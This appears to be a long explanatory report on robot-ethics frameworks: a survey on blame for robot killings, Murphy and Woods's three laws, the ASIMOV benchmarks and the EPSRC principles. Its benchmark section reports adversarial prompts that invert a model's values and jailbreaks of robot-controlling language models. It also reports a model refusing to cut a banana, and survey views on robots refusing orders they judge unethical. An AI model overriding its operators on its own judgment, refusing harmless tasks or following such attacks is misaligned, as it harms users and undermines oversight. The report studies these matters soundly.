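| Politicians | 49% | 60% |
| Robot itself | 19% | 40% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because a respondent could hold both the designer and the generals "very significantly" responsible, and clearly many did. So the 71% does not mean that roboticists assigned designers 71% of the blame, or that most would blame the designer first.

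Designers' ratings rose the most with the move to autonomy, by 29 points. Designers ranked below politicians when a soldier controlled the robot, but close behind the senior military when the robot was autonomous. Moshkina and Arkin took this to mean that responsibility moves to the robot and its maker as control moves away from the soldier. That is a natural reading, but the list for the autonomous robot also left out the soldier. People who have just given a soldier the top rating may rate everyone else lower by comparison, and may rate them higher when there is no soldier to blame. The survey cannot separate this comparison effect from the effect of autonomy. The comparison effect might help to explain why every party's rating rose, including that of politicians, who are no more involved in firing the weapon in one case than in the other.

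Dislike of the robots may also have raised the blame figures. Averaged over several kinds of war, 65% of the roboticists accepted that a soldier might take human life within the laws of war, 54% accepted this for a robot under a soldier's control, and 31% for an autonomous robot. A respondent who thinks nobody should field such a machine has a reason to blame everyone who helped to field it, a connection Moshkina and Arkin noticed themselves.

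Moshkina and Arkin were somewhat surprised that roboticists blamed the robot at all. Among all 430 respondents, 27% held the autonomous robot "very significantly" responsible, 41% held it "not at all" responsible, and about 27% chose one of the three ratings in between. Respondents may have understood "responsible" differently. It can mean that something caused the death, as when a storm is responsible for a power cut, or that it deserves blame and ought to make amends. A robot easily fits only the first sense. Moshkina and Arkin did not say which sense they meant.

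The other groups answered much as the roboticists did. For the autonomous robot, the shares choosing the top two ratings were as follows.

| Party | Roboticists | Military | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level military authorities | 79% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Robot designer | 71% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| Politicians | 60% | 53% | 46% | 61% |
| Robot itself | 40% | 33% | 40% | 45% |

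People with military experience were the least inclined to blame senior officers, and people with policymaking experience were the least inclined to blame politicians. Roboticists were not similarly lenient towards designers. Their figure for blaming designers was only four points below the public's and about the same as the military's and the policymakers', which is some evidence that they were not trying to shift responsibility to the army.

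These comparisons are weak, though. A gap of 14 points among 69 policymakers is about ten people. The groups also overlap, since 27% of the roboticists had military experience and 16% had made policy. Roboticists therefore made up about half of each group (roughly 63 of the 127 people in the military column and 37 of the 69 policymakers), so it is not very surprising that both groups agreed with the roboticists.

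Where people grew up mattered more than these occupations. Roboticists raised in the United States were less willing to blame the parties involved than those raised elsewhere. Their average blame rating for a robot under a soldier's control was 3.0 ("somewhat"), against 2.4 for the others, on a scale where 1 is "very significantly". A survey with more roboticists from Europe or Asia could have found noticeably more blame.

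The military setting limits what the results can show about other robots. An army has a chain of command and orders its own weapons into use, while a hospital buys a product from a company that may know more about it than the hospital does. Moshkina and Arkin's list included a designer but no manufacturer, so respondents who wanted to blame the firm had to pick the designer or nobody. They also had to treat a robot as either fully under human control or not controlled at all. The hospital delivery robot fits neither description, because a supervisor is nominally in control until the wireless link drops, and then the robot continues alone for 3 seconds. Going by their answers, 42% or 71% of the roboticists would hold its designer significantly responsible, depending on which description they applied.

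### Refusing an order

Moshkina and Arkin also asked whether an autonomous military robot should be able to refuse an order from a human commander that "it interprets to be unethical". Their shorter paper reports that 66% of the roboticists agreed or strongly agreed. The technical report puts the figure at 56%, with 25% strongly agreeing and 31% agreeing. Leaving out the 6% who had no opinion would raise this only to about 60%. The technical report gives 66% as the figure for the general public, so Moshkina and Arkin probably copied the wrong group's number into the shorter paper. Either figure is a majority, but 56% is a much weaker one, and 19% of the roboticists strongly disagreed.

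Roboticists raised in the United States were neutral on average, and the majority was due to those raised elsewhere. Policymakers were the most reluctant group, at 49%. Two-thirds of the roboticists wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 2% would accept lower ones.

Moshkina and Arkin concluded that respondents may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about a human keeping control of it. The question doesn't quite support this, because it refers to the robot's judgment with the word "interprets" but doesn't specify how often the robot would misinterpret an order. And a military robot that refuses an order will usually be refusing to shoot, which many people would consider the safer mistake. Someone could agree for that reason and still be appalled by a robot that refused an order to stop.

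Asimov's robots had a similar power, since the First Law obliged them to disobey an order to hurt someone. The roboticists who approved of letting robots refuse orders did not generally think it relieved the designer of responsibility, given that 71% of the whole group held the designer of an autonomous robot significantly responsible. The two views are compatible, because someone decided which orders the robot would refuse and can answer for that decision.

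### Studies since 2020

It is hard to tell whether roboticists would still answer as they did in 2007, because recent studies of them tend to approach ethics differently. Fleres, Veling and colleagues (2023), in *Integrative Robo-Ethics*, discussed roboticists' attitudes to ethics and proposed bringing researchers from other disciplines into the robotics lab. Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, gave doctoral students short cases about disaster robots that contained ethical tensions, to explore their ability to recognize an ethical issue and attach importance to it. They wrote that researchers had studied this ability widely in healthcare and business but apparently hardly at all in robotics.

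In *Responsible Robotics* (2023), students on a robotics course completed a sentence beginning "I believe a responsible roboticist is one who...". One wrote that such a person considers the negative externalities of their decisions and works to combat them. Another said this was more or less the first time a computer science class had focused on the ethics of the technology. The students were describing how roboticists should behave when designing a robot, whereas Moshkina and Arkin's respondents were judging a death that had already happened. Someone who believes designers should think ahead about consequences might still blame the army when an armed robot kills the wrong person.

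The nearest later evidence on blame comes from people judging self-driving car crashes rather than from roboticists judging their own profession. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports earlier research finding that people hold users more responsible when a car is only partly autonomous and blame developers more when it is fully autonomous. The roboticists' answers moved in the same direction in 2007.

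## 2009: Murphy and Woods's three laws of responsible robotics

Moshkina and Arkin had asked whom people would blame after a robot killed someone by mistake. Robin Murphy and David Woods were more interested in what the people blamed should have done beforehand. Their article "Beyond Asimov," in the July/August 2009 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's.

### Why they wrote it

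Murphy, of Texas A&M University, works on robots for disaster sites, where one person operates the robot and another may be trapped in front of it. Her fieldwork had convinced her that the mismatch between rescue robots and the mental abilities of the people using them limited the robots more than weak locomotion, communications and sensors did. This was why students' enthusiasm for Asimov's laws annoyed her so much.

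In her post for CRASAR, Murphy named *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, as the book that provoked her. It had annoyed Woods so much that he texted her to drop everything and read it. She thought the book unintentionally made a strong case that Asimov would get sued if he manufactured robots. She drafted alternative laws one Saturday morning, and Woods, who ran a laboratory at Ohio State University and specialised in the safety of automated systems, added examples of automation going wrong. Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's, because keeping his literary form helped to make the point. Woods thought that anyone who really wanted laws should start afresh, and Murphy agreed. Mirroring Asimov probably explains some oddities in the result, such as a law about a robot's self-protection in an article about human responsibility.

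In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods complained that popular culture was "anti-people, pro-robot" because it treated robots as perfect versions of ourselves. He also believed Asimov never intended engineers to follow the laws to the letter. That is hard to reconcile with the essays McCauley had read, but Murphy and Woods's argument doesn't depend on what Asimov intended.

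Murphy and Woods used the definitions in *Moral Machines* to class Asimov's laws as functional morality, which leaves moral decisions to the robot. They counted the decisions, assumptions, analyses and investments of the people behind a robot as operational morality.

The hospital accident can illustrate the difference. In functional terms, the delivery robot failed to avoid a patient. In operational terms, an engineer decided what the robot would do without a wireless link, and a manager decided how many robots one person would watch. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the operational one identifies people who could have acted differently months earlier. Murphy and Woods expected these links to human decisions to stay important no matter how autonomous robots became.

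### What they had against Asimov's laws

Murphy and Woods thought Asimov's First Law was already out of date. Armies were arming robots, South Korea had published videos of robotic border guards, and some people had proposed letting military robots fire at anything that moved. Even an unarmed robot could not infallibly recognise people, perceive their intentions or interpret a scene. Many robots, like the heat-avoiding one in Murphy's complaint, relied on indirect cues that worked only in restricted settings.

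Murphy and Woods thought it a bigger problem that Asimov's First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally, the robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable. They predicted that after an accident, the people affected would look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. They added that manufacturers and organisations still commonly blame accidents on human error, even when the machine was operating by itself.

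Murphy and Woods described accountability as a cycle in which people expect to be asked to explain their decisions, prepare for that, and face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. A robot would have to take part in this cycle itself to count as a moral agent.

Murphy and Woods objected to Asimov's Second Law because robots could not understand open-ended conversation, let alone the gestures, posture and facial expressions that people add to their words. They did find its idea that robots and people should take notice of each other useful. They asked whether it is enough for a robot in a hospital corridor not to hit anyone, or whether it should also acknowledge people, perhaps with an "excuse me" or a nod of its camera.

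Murphy and Woods complained that too few robots met the Third Law. A cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner could detect stairs, but many expensive robots could not protect themselves. Designers of bomb-disposal robots left all safety to a remote operator, who might be tired or overloaded and worked through a poor interface with a time delay. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. The remedy had existed since the 1960s, but it needed extra sensors, and customers who were too sure nothing would go wrong saw no reason to pay for them.

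### The three laws

The replacement laws run as follows, partly in Murphy and Woods's own words and with explanations in brackets.

1. A human "may not deploy a robot" unless the "work system" (the robot together with the people who work with it) meets the "highest legal and professional standards" for both safety and ethics.
2. A robot has to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles".
3. A robot "must be endowed" with enough "situated autonomy" (freedom to act by itself in the situation it is in) to protect itself, though only if it can still hand over control smoothly to others (usually people) and keeps to the first two laws.

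To keep them apart from Asimov's, it helps to call them the deployment law, the response law and the transfer law.

Only the deployment law is worded as a duty on a human. The other two have "a robot" as their subject, as Asimov's laws do. The transfer law's phrase "must be endowed" doesn't identify who must do the endowing, a fault Clarke later also found in the 2017 IEEE document. Murphy and Woods explain in the surrounding text that designers must do it, but readers won't see that explanation if the laws are quoted alone, as Asimov's usually are.

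The response and transfer laws could easily name the people they leave out. The response law could become "A maker must build a robot that can respond differently to people in different roles, and an operator must decide who has which role." The transfer law could become "A maker may not sell a robot that can leave a person in control without giving that person the time and means to take over." These versions are longer and would have broken the parallel with Asimov's laws.

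### What the deployment law asks for

The deployment law covers the whole "work system", so a robot that passes every test can still be unfit for use if its operator has too many other robots to watch. Murphy and Woods wanted developers to start with safety and only then add the interesting hardware and software. They recommended tools that the aerospace, medical and chemical industries already used, including training, checklists for emergencies, safety officers, and formal safety plans, which need not be long to be effective.

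They also praised medical device makers for using failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would happen next. For the delivery robot, an engineer who listed "wireless link drops" would also have to write down the effect. If the effect was "robot continues at 1.2 metres per second with nobody watching", the engineer could see the danger before anyone was hurt.

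Mobile-robot researchers had a worse record, according to Murphy and Woods. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles, but lacked some of the permissions it needed and had to stop in Kansas. Some research groups preferred to ask forgiveness afterwards. Murphy and Woods feared that this attitude would spread from universities to industry, and warned that one accident could end a branch of research even if nobody was legally at fault.

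They wanted every robot to carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that shows what it was doing when something went wrong. Engineers could use the recordings to find faults and investigate accidents. In the hospital, a recorder could show when the link dropped, whether any sensor had detected the patient, and whether anyone had sent a stop command. The maker, the hospital and the supervisor would then have fewer facts to dispute.

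Their most specific example concerns communication. Wireless signals fail unpredictably, yet in 2009 developers did not routinely program robots to, for example, return home when the signal is lost or stop when satellite positioning fails. Murphy and Woods rejected the excuse that a particular failure was unforeseeable, because an engineer who may not know when the link will drop can still be nearly certain that it will drop at some point.

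Suppose the maker had given the delivery robot a stop function that takes 0.2 seconds to detect a lost link and then brakes at 2 m/s².

- Before braking, the robot travels 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 metres.
- While braking, it travels 1.2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.36 metres.
- In total it travels 0.60 metres, and it comes to rest after 0.2 + 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.8 seconds.

Without the function, the robot kept moving for 3.6 metres. With it, the robot would have stopped 3 metres short of a patient standing at the end of that stretch.

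A robot that reacts to every gap of 0.2 seconds may stop constantly in a building with patchy coverage, and a stopped robot can block a bed or a fire door. If the robot waited a full second before braking, it would travel 1.2 + 0.36 = 1.56 metres, still less than half the original distance. Somebody has to choose the delay and record the reason in a safety plan.

Murphy and Woods suggested that developers ask themselves what a group of IEEE experts, writing about their robot after an accident, would conclude about its safety and their professionalism. The test is useful because developers can apply it before releasing a robot. For example, they would find it hard to justify a delivery robot with no stop function, because people have recommended one since 2009.

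### Responding to people according to their roles

Asimov's robots obey any human, and Clarke had noticed that an attacker could exploit this. Murphy and Woods replaced obedience with responsiveness. A robot might ignore a hacker, ask a person without authority to have a superior confirm an order, or warn someone who interferes with police work. Woods explained in the Ohio State University release that designers would build the robot to respond to a suitable set of orders from a limited number of people. This is much easier than building one that understands everybody, which is one reason he and Murphy thought their laws were more feasible than Asimov's.

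A person's role also affects how the robot should communicate. People who meet the robot casually may need ordinary speech, while a trained team can coordinate with it through gestures and body position.

In the hospital, the supervisor might be able to start, stop and reroute a robot, and a nurse might be able to call it or hold it for a minute. A patient should be able to make it stop or move aside but not send it to another ward. The robot also has to respond to someone who walks in front of it without giving an order. A technician can easily test the robot's behaviour by playing each role and recording what happens.

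Responding to people according to their roles can conflict with safety. If anyone can stop a hospital robot, a bored visitor can delay a delivery of medicine, but if only staff can stop it, a patient with a trapped foot has to wait for a nurse. Most people would accept some delayed medicine so that everyone can use the stop button, but they may decide differently for a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre. The response law requires someone to settle such cases but doesn't specify how.

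### Handing over control

The transfer law combines self-protection with a warning about handovers. In its simplest mechanism, guarded motion, a person drives the robot but the robot's software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit, unless the person explicitly orders them. In Woods's example, a robot should not drive off a ledge by accident, but a person may sometimes need it to.

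Control does not always pass to the human. Murphy and Woods pointed out that some aircraft do not let a pilot override certain automatic protections when there is no time for a human to react. Designers therefore have to identify in advance which situations call for a transfer, and whether the robot or the person is better informed in each. Read strictly, the law requires a smooth transfer only as a condition on the robot's self-protection, so it would not cover a robot that hits a patient while in no danger itself. Murphy and Woods clearly meant the requirement to apply more widely, since they call ignoring the research on bad handovers a violation of designers' ethical obligation.

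The best measurements of handovers come from cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They counted takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking, because a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver has understood the situation.

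One analysis they cite covers 520 cases from the research literature. The average takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Another covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers in a manufacturer's car may be expecting to intervene, which could explain part of the difference. In both settings the times are skewed, so a fair number of drivers need much longer than the mean, and a system designed for the average driver will fail them.

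Drivers also need time after they take over. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds in total. Researchers often use 7 seconds, although some found that drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of what was happening. In the studies that reported enough detail, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended margin on top of that averaged 6 seconds. Drivers may treat a much longer warning as a false alarm.

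At the hospital robot's speed, 2.72 seconds is 3.3 metres of travel, nearly the whole distance the robot covered unsupervised. The full 8.65 seconds is more than 10 metres, so a robot would need to ask for help 10 metres before it reached trouble. A handover on the move could not have worked here, however alert the supervisor was, because the link failed without warning and the request would have had to travel over it. The robot has to stop first and then hand over control, so that the supervisor can take as long as necessary.

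The driving figures are only a rough guide to hospitals. Drivers sit in the vehicle facing the road, while a supervisor of twelve robots has to find the right screen and work out which corridor it shows, so the supervisor probably needs longer. But a delivery robot at walking pace can stop in a fraction of the distance a car needs, so stopping is a better option in a hospital than on a motorway.

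*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a set of tests from Google DeepMind that measures, among other things, whether a model can predict that a task is impossible and request human help when it is uncertain. These tests cover the robot's part in a handover, but the takeover studies show that the person's part needs testing too.

### Who broke which law in the hospital

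The hospital breached the deployment law, which applied because the hospital put the robots to work. The "work system" included one supervisor for twelve robots and a corridor with unreliable coverage. The hospital should have tested what a robot does when its link fails.

The maker breached the transfer law, or at least the duty on designers that Murphy and Woods read into it, by selling a robot that could leave nobody in control for 3 seconds. Whether it also breached the deployment law depends on what "deploy" means. Most of Murphy and Woods's advice on that law is for developers, so they clearly meant it to cover them. But a firm that sells a robot to a hospital could argue that the hospital deployed it.

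The supervisor did not breach any of the laws. The deployment law applies to the decision to use the system, which the supervisor did not make, and the failure left the supervisor unable to stop the robot. Nothing in the facts suggests a breach of the response law either, unless the robot should have reacted to the patient as a person in its path.

Some of this would change with facts that the example leaves out. If the maker had warned the hospital in writing that its robots continue without a link, the hospital's breach would be much worse. If the maker had claimed that they stop, the hospital would have a decent but incomplete excuse, since the hospital could still have tested them. The three laws are useful for identifying breaches, but they don't specify how to divide compensation, so two parties who have each broken a different law can still dispute who should pay.

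### Whose standards, and whose roles?

"Highest" is hard to apply. A delivery robot that moved at 0.3 metres per second would stop within about 8 centimetres of losing its link, instead of 60, but it would take four times as long to deliver anything. A safer and less useful version of a robot nearly always exists, so "highest" can't simply mean "as safe as possible". It presumably means the strictest standard already written, but legal standards differ between countries, and professional ones depend on the profession.

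The existing standards may also miss some harms. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) criticises them as narrow and focused on hardware, and calls for attention to psychological and social dimensions as well. A robot could meet every limit on force and speed and still terrify a confused patient at night. Murphy and Woods's test of what IEEE experts would conclude partly addresses this problem, because experts can criticise a robot on points that no standard covers. But the experts in the test are hypothetical, real experts may disagree, and people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

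The response law raises the question of who assigns the roles. Probably the hospital should assign them, since it knows who its staff are, and the maker should give it the means, since it knows what its robot can distinguish. *ARC* (2026) makes the related point that tests like ASIMOV-Agentic measure how a model behaves under test conditions but do not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Whether the hospital or the maker assigned the roles, patients would have no say unless someone consulted them, as Clarke had recommended.

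*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Computer Society, 2016) raises a more basic objection. It argues that Murphy and Woods's laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions, when such decisions are grounded in the interdependence of human and machine. If so, Murphy and Woods made the same assumption they had criticized in Asimov.

The objection doesn't apply to the deployment law, which places no requirements on the robot. It has more force against the response law, because "as appropriate" sounds like an instruction to use judgment. Much depends on how engineers implement it. If the hospital gives nurses a badge that unlocks certain commands, the robot only has to check the badge, and people made the moral decision when they issued it. If the robot has to work out from someone's behaviour whether she is a nurse, a visitor or a thief in a uniform, it is making a judgment that matters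 morally. Murphy and Woods leaned towards the second kind of robot in their research plans, which called for robots that could perceive people's roles from social cues. They acknowledged the irony that their laws require more capable robots than the laws they were criticising.

### Two arguments, and what language models change

Murphy and Woods combined two arguments against Asimov's laws. The first was that robots could not recognise people or understand language well enough to follow the laws. The second was that people should answer for what robots do, however capable the robots are. The first argument depends on the state of technology, which has changed a great deal.

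The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has used language models to control robots and tried to measure how well the models judge danger. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions drawn partly from American hospital injury reports. A question describes or shows a situation and gives an instruction, such as to leave a wet hallway without warning signs. The model judges whether the instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters.

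They also gave the model sets of written rules, or constitutions, like the one in AutoRT. Asimov or other people had written some of these, and a language model generated the rest from images of hazardous situations and from science fiction. An automatic process then invented cases where the rules failed and amended the rules. In an adversarial version of the test, they prompted the model to swap good and bad while still following any rules it had. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

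| Rules given to the model | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution (128 rules, ten rounds) | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Random guessing scores about 50%. With a normal prompt, Asimov's laws, which Murphy and Woods thought no robot could follow, did slightly better than no rules, and amending them made the results worse. The model without rules was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question, so the real benefit of rules is uncertain when nobody is tampering with the model. The benefit is much clearer with the adversarial prompt, where long and specific rules left the model less room to apply its inverted values. But the best constitution was nearly 300,000 characters long, which is far too much for a hospital manager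 to check.

Even with this constitution, the model's judgments differed from people's about one time in eight under the normal prompt. In a live demonstration, a model told someone not to cut a banana because its rules protected fragile objects. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that no constitution can be perfect or work without common sense, and they did not intend theirs for uses that need safety guarantees. They also expected local people to edit the rules. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever someone is nearby, while a hospital may need robots that keep working around people.

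Their approach does little to stop the hacker discussed under the response law. They report that other researchers had tricked language models controlling robots into dangerous behaviour with a 100% success rate. A separate model that checked each instruction caught all the dangerous commands in seven driving situations, where it could compare the command with camera images. No written rule will help a robot that has only text to go on if someone describes a bomb as a cake.

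A second version of the benchmark tested perception more thoroughly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. These three identified the most likely injury from written descriptions 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on video, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percentage points lower and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.

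Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for the delivery robot to travel 0.9 metres. Another test gave the models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects it could handle safely. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models generally did worse, but a robot that cannot wait for a distant data centre needs a small, fast model. Further training on such limits helped, and the specially trained models followed them better than all the others.

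According to Parada, models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 let a humanoid robot carry out a spoken-style request to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. Murphy and Woods had placed robust language understanding beyond the frontiers of AI, which is no longer true for requests like this one. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports that one of the models stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it only when the area is clear.

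Google DeepMind is more cautious elsewhere. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this kind of stopping is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on an earlier model, describes several layers of protection, with the language model's judgment at the top and conventional collision avoidance underneath. So even the people building these robots don't rely on language understanding alone to keep people safe. *LEASH* (2026) found that robots run by current models worked smoothly in simulated scenes but struggled in similar real ones to balance their task against working with the people there.

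The feasibility argument no longer holds in its strongest form, because robots can now follow spoken rules and usually detect people. Murphy and Woods were right that robots cannot recognise people infallibly, but humans sometimes fail at this too. The remaining question is how often robots fail at these tasks.

The accountability argument has held up better. It never depended on robots being incompetent, and as robots take on more tasks among people, they will probably cause more accidents that someone must answer for. Murphy and Woods described accountability as giving an explanation and facing consequences if it is inadequate. Robots can now produce something like an explanation, since the models in Sermanet and colleagues' work can give a reason for refusing an instruction and cite the rule they applied. But the explanation may not give the real cause of what the robot did, and the robot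 faces no consequences if investigators reject it.

Murphy and Woods's prediction that people will hold a robot's makers and users responsible, rather than the robot, is weakened by Moshkina and Arkin's survey, in which a sizeable minority of roboticists held the robot responsible too, whatever they meant by that. The better reason to hold people responsible is practical, since they can change the design, compensate the injured and stop using the machine.

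Companies that supply robot software can also use this principle to protect themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of one of the July models, prohibits using the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. A hospital that ran its delivery robots on this model would very likely be breaking the supplier's conditions even before any link failed. The condition helps by giving the hospital a clear warning and a clear duty, much as the deployment law does. But it also lets the supplier argue that the hospital should bear all the liability. The deployment law does not directly answer that argument, because it binds whoever deploys the robot and suppliers appear only in the commentary.

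## 2010–2011: The five British principles for designers, builders and users

Murphy and Woods were both specialists. In September 2010, a little over a year after they wrote their laws, two public funders of British research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), brought together a much more mixed group to discuss the ethics of robots. The group wrote five rules for people who design, build and use robots, now usually called the EPSRC principles.

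### The retreat

The retreat grew out of a discussion of robot ethics by the EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel in November 2009. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, blogged from the meeting on 30 September. His post, *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (Winfield, 2010), describes about 25 people in a hotel in the New Forest, in southern England. Most worked on robotics and AI, and the rest came from psychology, law, ethics, philosophy, cultural studies, performance, art history, industry and journalism. Vivienne Parry chaired the meeting and is one of the fourteen people named on the published text.

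Nobody had asked the group for rules. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the fourteen, thought the councils had wanted only a discussion, or perhaps only to be able to say that a meeting had taken place. Bryson (2016) writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics wanted something to show for their time, so everyone spent much of the last day drafting. Winfield had always insisted that Asimov's laws had no value, but he changed his mind at the retreat because rewriting them had produced something useful.

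Public fear was one of the main reasons for the meeting. The councils told participants that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, which would severely threaten the economy. Bryson also recalled that the government worried about particular people spreading fear of robots in the media, and wanted the press to pay more attention to how safe robots were. Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer at the retreat, had similar worries. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), she blamed an inherited fear of runaway killer robots and hoped to avoid the kind of backlash that had met genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine.

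The principles were partly an exercise in public relations, which gave the sponsors a reason to prefer rules that sounded good over rules that imposed burdens. The drafters still did not write only what their sponsors wanted to hear. Bryson reports that the participants, rather than the government, raised two of the more awkward points: that robots are not responsible parties under the law, and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. The councils' representatives knew that this would anger some of the best researchers they funded.

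The principles have no legal force. The EPSRC funds research and does not regulate companies. Boden and colleagues called the rules a "living document" and not "hard-and-fast laws", and hoped to start a wider discussion. When a reader of Edwards's blog asked whether existing law was already sufficient, she replied that the rules were a blueprint for designers and users and were meant "above all, to reassure the public". Bryson still considers them policy, because much of the affected community agreed on them and a public body published them. She also thinks such documents should be hard to change, so that people do not dither.

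The principles proved very hard to change. *Revisiting Asimov* (Winfield, 2011) explains that British roboticists received the draft in February 2011, a workshop at the European Robotics Forum in Sweden discussed it in April, and *New Scientist* covered it in May. The EPSRC was collecting comments for a revision. Five years later, *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports, a workshop at a convention in Sheffield agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". But the version that the drafters published in a journal in 2017 differs from the 2011 text only in small corrections of grammar and consistency.

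### From three laws to five

Edwards wrote the first draft on the back of an envelope. She reasoned that robots would not be able to understand or obey commands in ordinary language in the foreseeable future, but that the people who design, buy, operate and modify them understand language, law and social ethics. She concluded that the laws should be for roboticists, an idea she credited to Winfield. The group then reworked her three laws, and a small subgroup that included Winfield and Bryson added two more. Edwards posted her own version on 1 October 2010, after the five were written but before the councils released them.

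The final rules come in two versions, a "semi-legal" one and a looser one for the general public. The table shows both alongside Edwards's draft.

| Rule | Edwards's draft | Final semi-legal wording | Final general wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots are "multi-use tools", and nobody should design them "solely or primarily to kill", except for national security | As in the draft, but "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans" | "Robots should not be designed as weapons, except for national security reasons" |
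| 2 | "Humans are responsible for the actions of robots", and should design and operate them to respect existing laws, rights and freedoms, including privacy, "as far as is practicable" | "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents"; the rest as in the draft | "Robots should be designed and operated to comply with existing law, including privacy" |
| 3 | Robots are products, and the design process should "assure their safety and security", though a robot may have "a reasonable capacity to safeguard" its integrity | As in the draft, without the words about integrity | "as with other products, they should be designed to be safe and secure" |
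| 4 | None | Robots are "manufactured artefacts"; nobody should design them "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be transparent" | "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users" |
| 5 | None | "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed" | Anyone should be able to discover who is responsible for a given robot |

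Edwards's first law would have allowed a robot built to injure people without killing them. The final version closes that gap by adding "or harm", and it narrows the rule by adding "humans". A reader of Edwards's blog pointed out that her draft ruled out automated abattoirs, as well as machines for assisted suicide and executions. The final wording allows the abattoirs but still rules out the other two, since neither serves national security. The drafters may not have thought about execution machines.

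Edwards's version of the second law had made humans responsible for everything robots do. The same reader objected that a robot may do something that neither its maker nor its user could reasonably have predicted, and that it may then be unfair to hold any individual responsible. The final wording only rules out robots being responsible. But in their commentary on the rule, Boden and colleagues restore the stronger claim, writing that if a robot's actions break the law, the legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings.

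The most deliberate deletion was the phrase about a robot's integrity. The group worried that it gave makers or owners a right to build in "self-defence", such as an electric shock for thieves and vandals, and decided that nobody should ever arm a robot to protect itself. Boden and colleagues note that this goes further than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse. The ban appears only in the commentary, and the rule itself no longer mentions self-protection. The deleted phrase could also have covered harmless self-protection, such as stopping at the top of a staircase, which Murphy and Woods wanted more robots to do. The final rules do not forbid this.

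Bryson describes the first three rules as corrections of Asimov's laws. A robot cannot be responsible for a killing, so rule 1 is that people should not build robots for that purpose. Bryson thinks that even the idea of obedience implies that the robot is a moral agent, so rule 2 replaces it with people's duty to comply with the law. Since a robot has no self to protect, rule 3 protects people from badly made robots. The group added the last two rules so that users would also understand that a robot is an owned and manufactured thing.

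### What each rule requires, and of whom

None of the five rules specifies who has to act. Robots "should be designed" in a certain way, for example, and the responsible person "should be attributed". The heading above the rules mentions designers, builders and users, but readers have to work out from the commentary which of them each rule binds.

Boden and colleagues explain rule 1 by comparing robots with other tools. A knife can spread butter or stab someone, and farmers shoot vermin with guns, so most societies control knives and guns without banning them. A determined user could probably turn any robot to violence, so the rule restricts only what robots are designed for, and the duty falls on designers and their employers. A buyer who taped a knife to a robot vacuum cleaner would not breach rule 1, nor would police officers who fixed an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, because neither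 robot was designed to kill. Other laws would have to deal with such cases. The drafters accepted that the rule would cost robot makers some business, but thought people would not otherwise accept robots as safe in civil society.

Rule 2 exists partly because designers are not lawyers and may break the law by accident while trying to make a robot as good as possible at its task. The drafters give the example of a care robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends what it records to a hospital. This may be medically useful, but the person also has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment. The designer should therefore consider off-switches and how long to keep the data. Bryson adds that people may treat a household robot as a pet or a trusted family member and forget that it can pass on everything it hears. The duty covers design and operation, so it binds owners and operators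 as well as makers.

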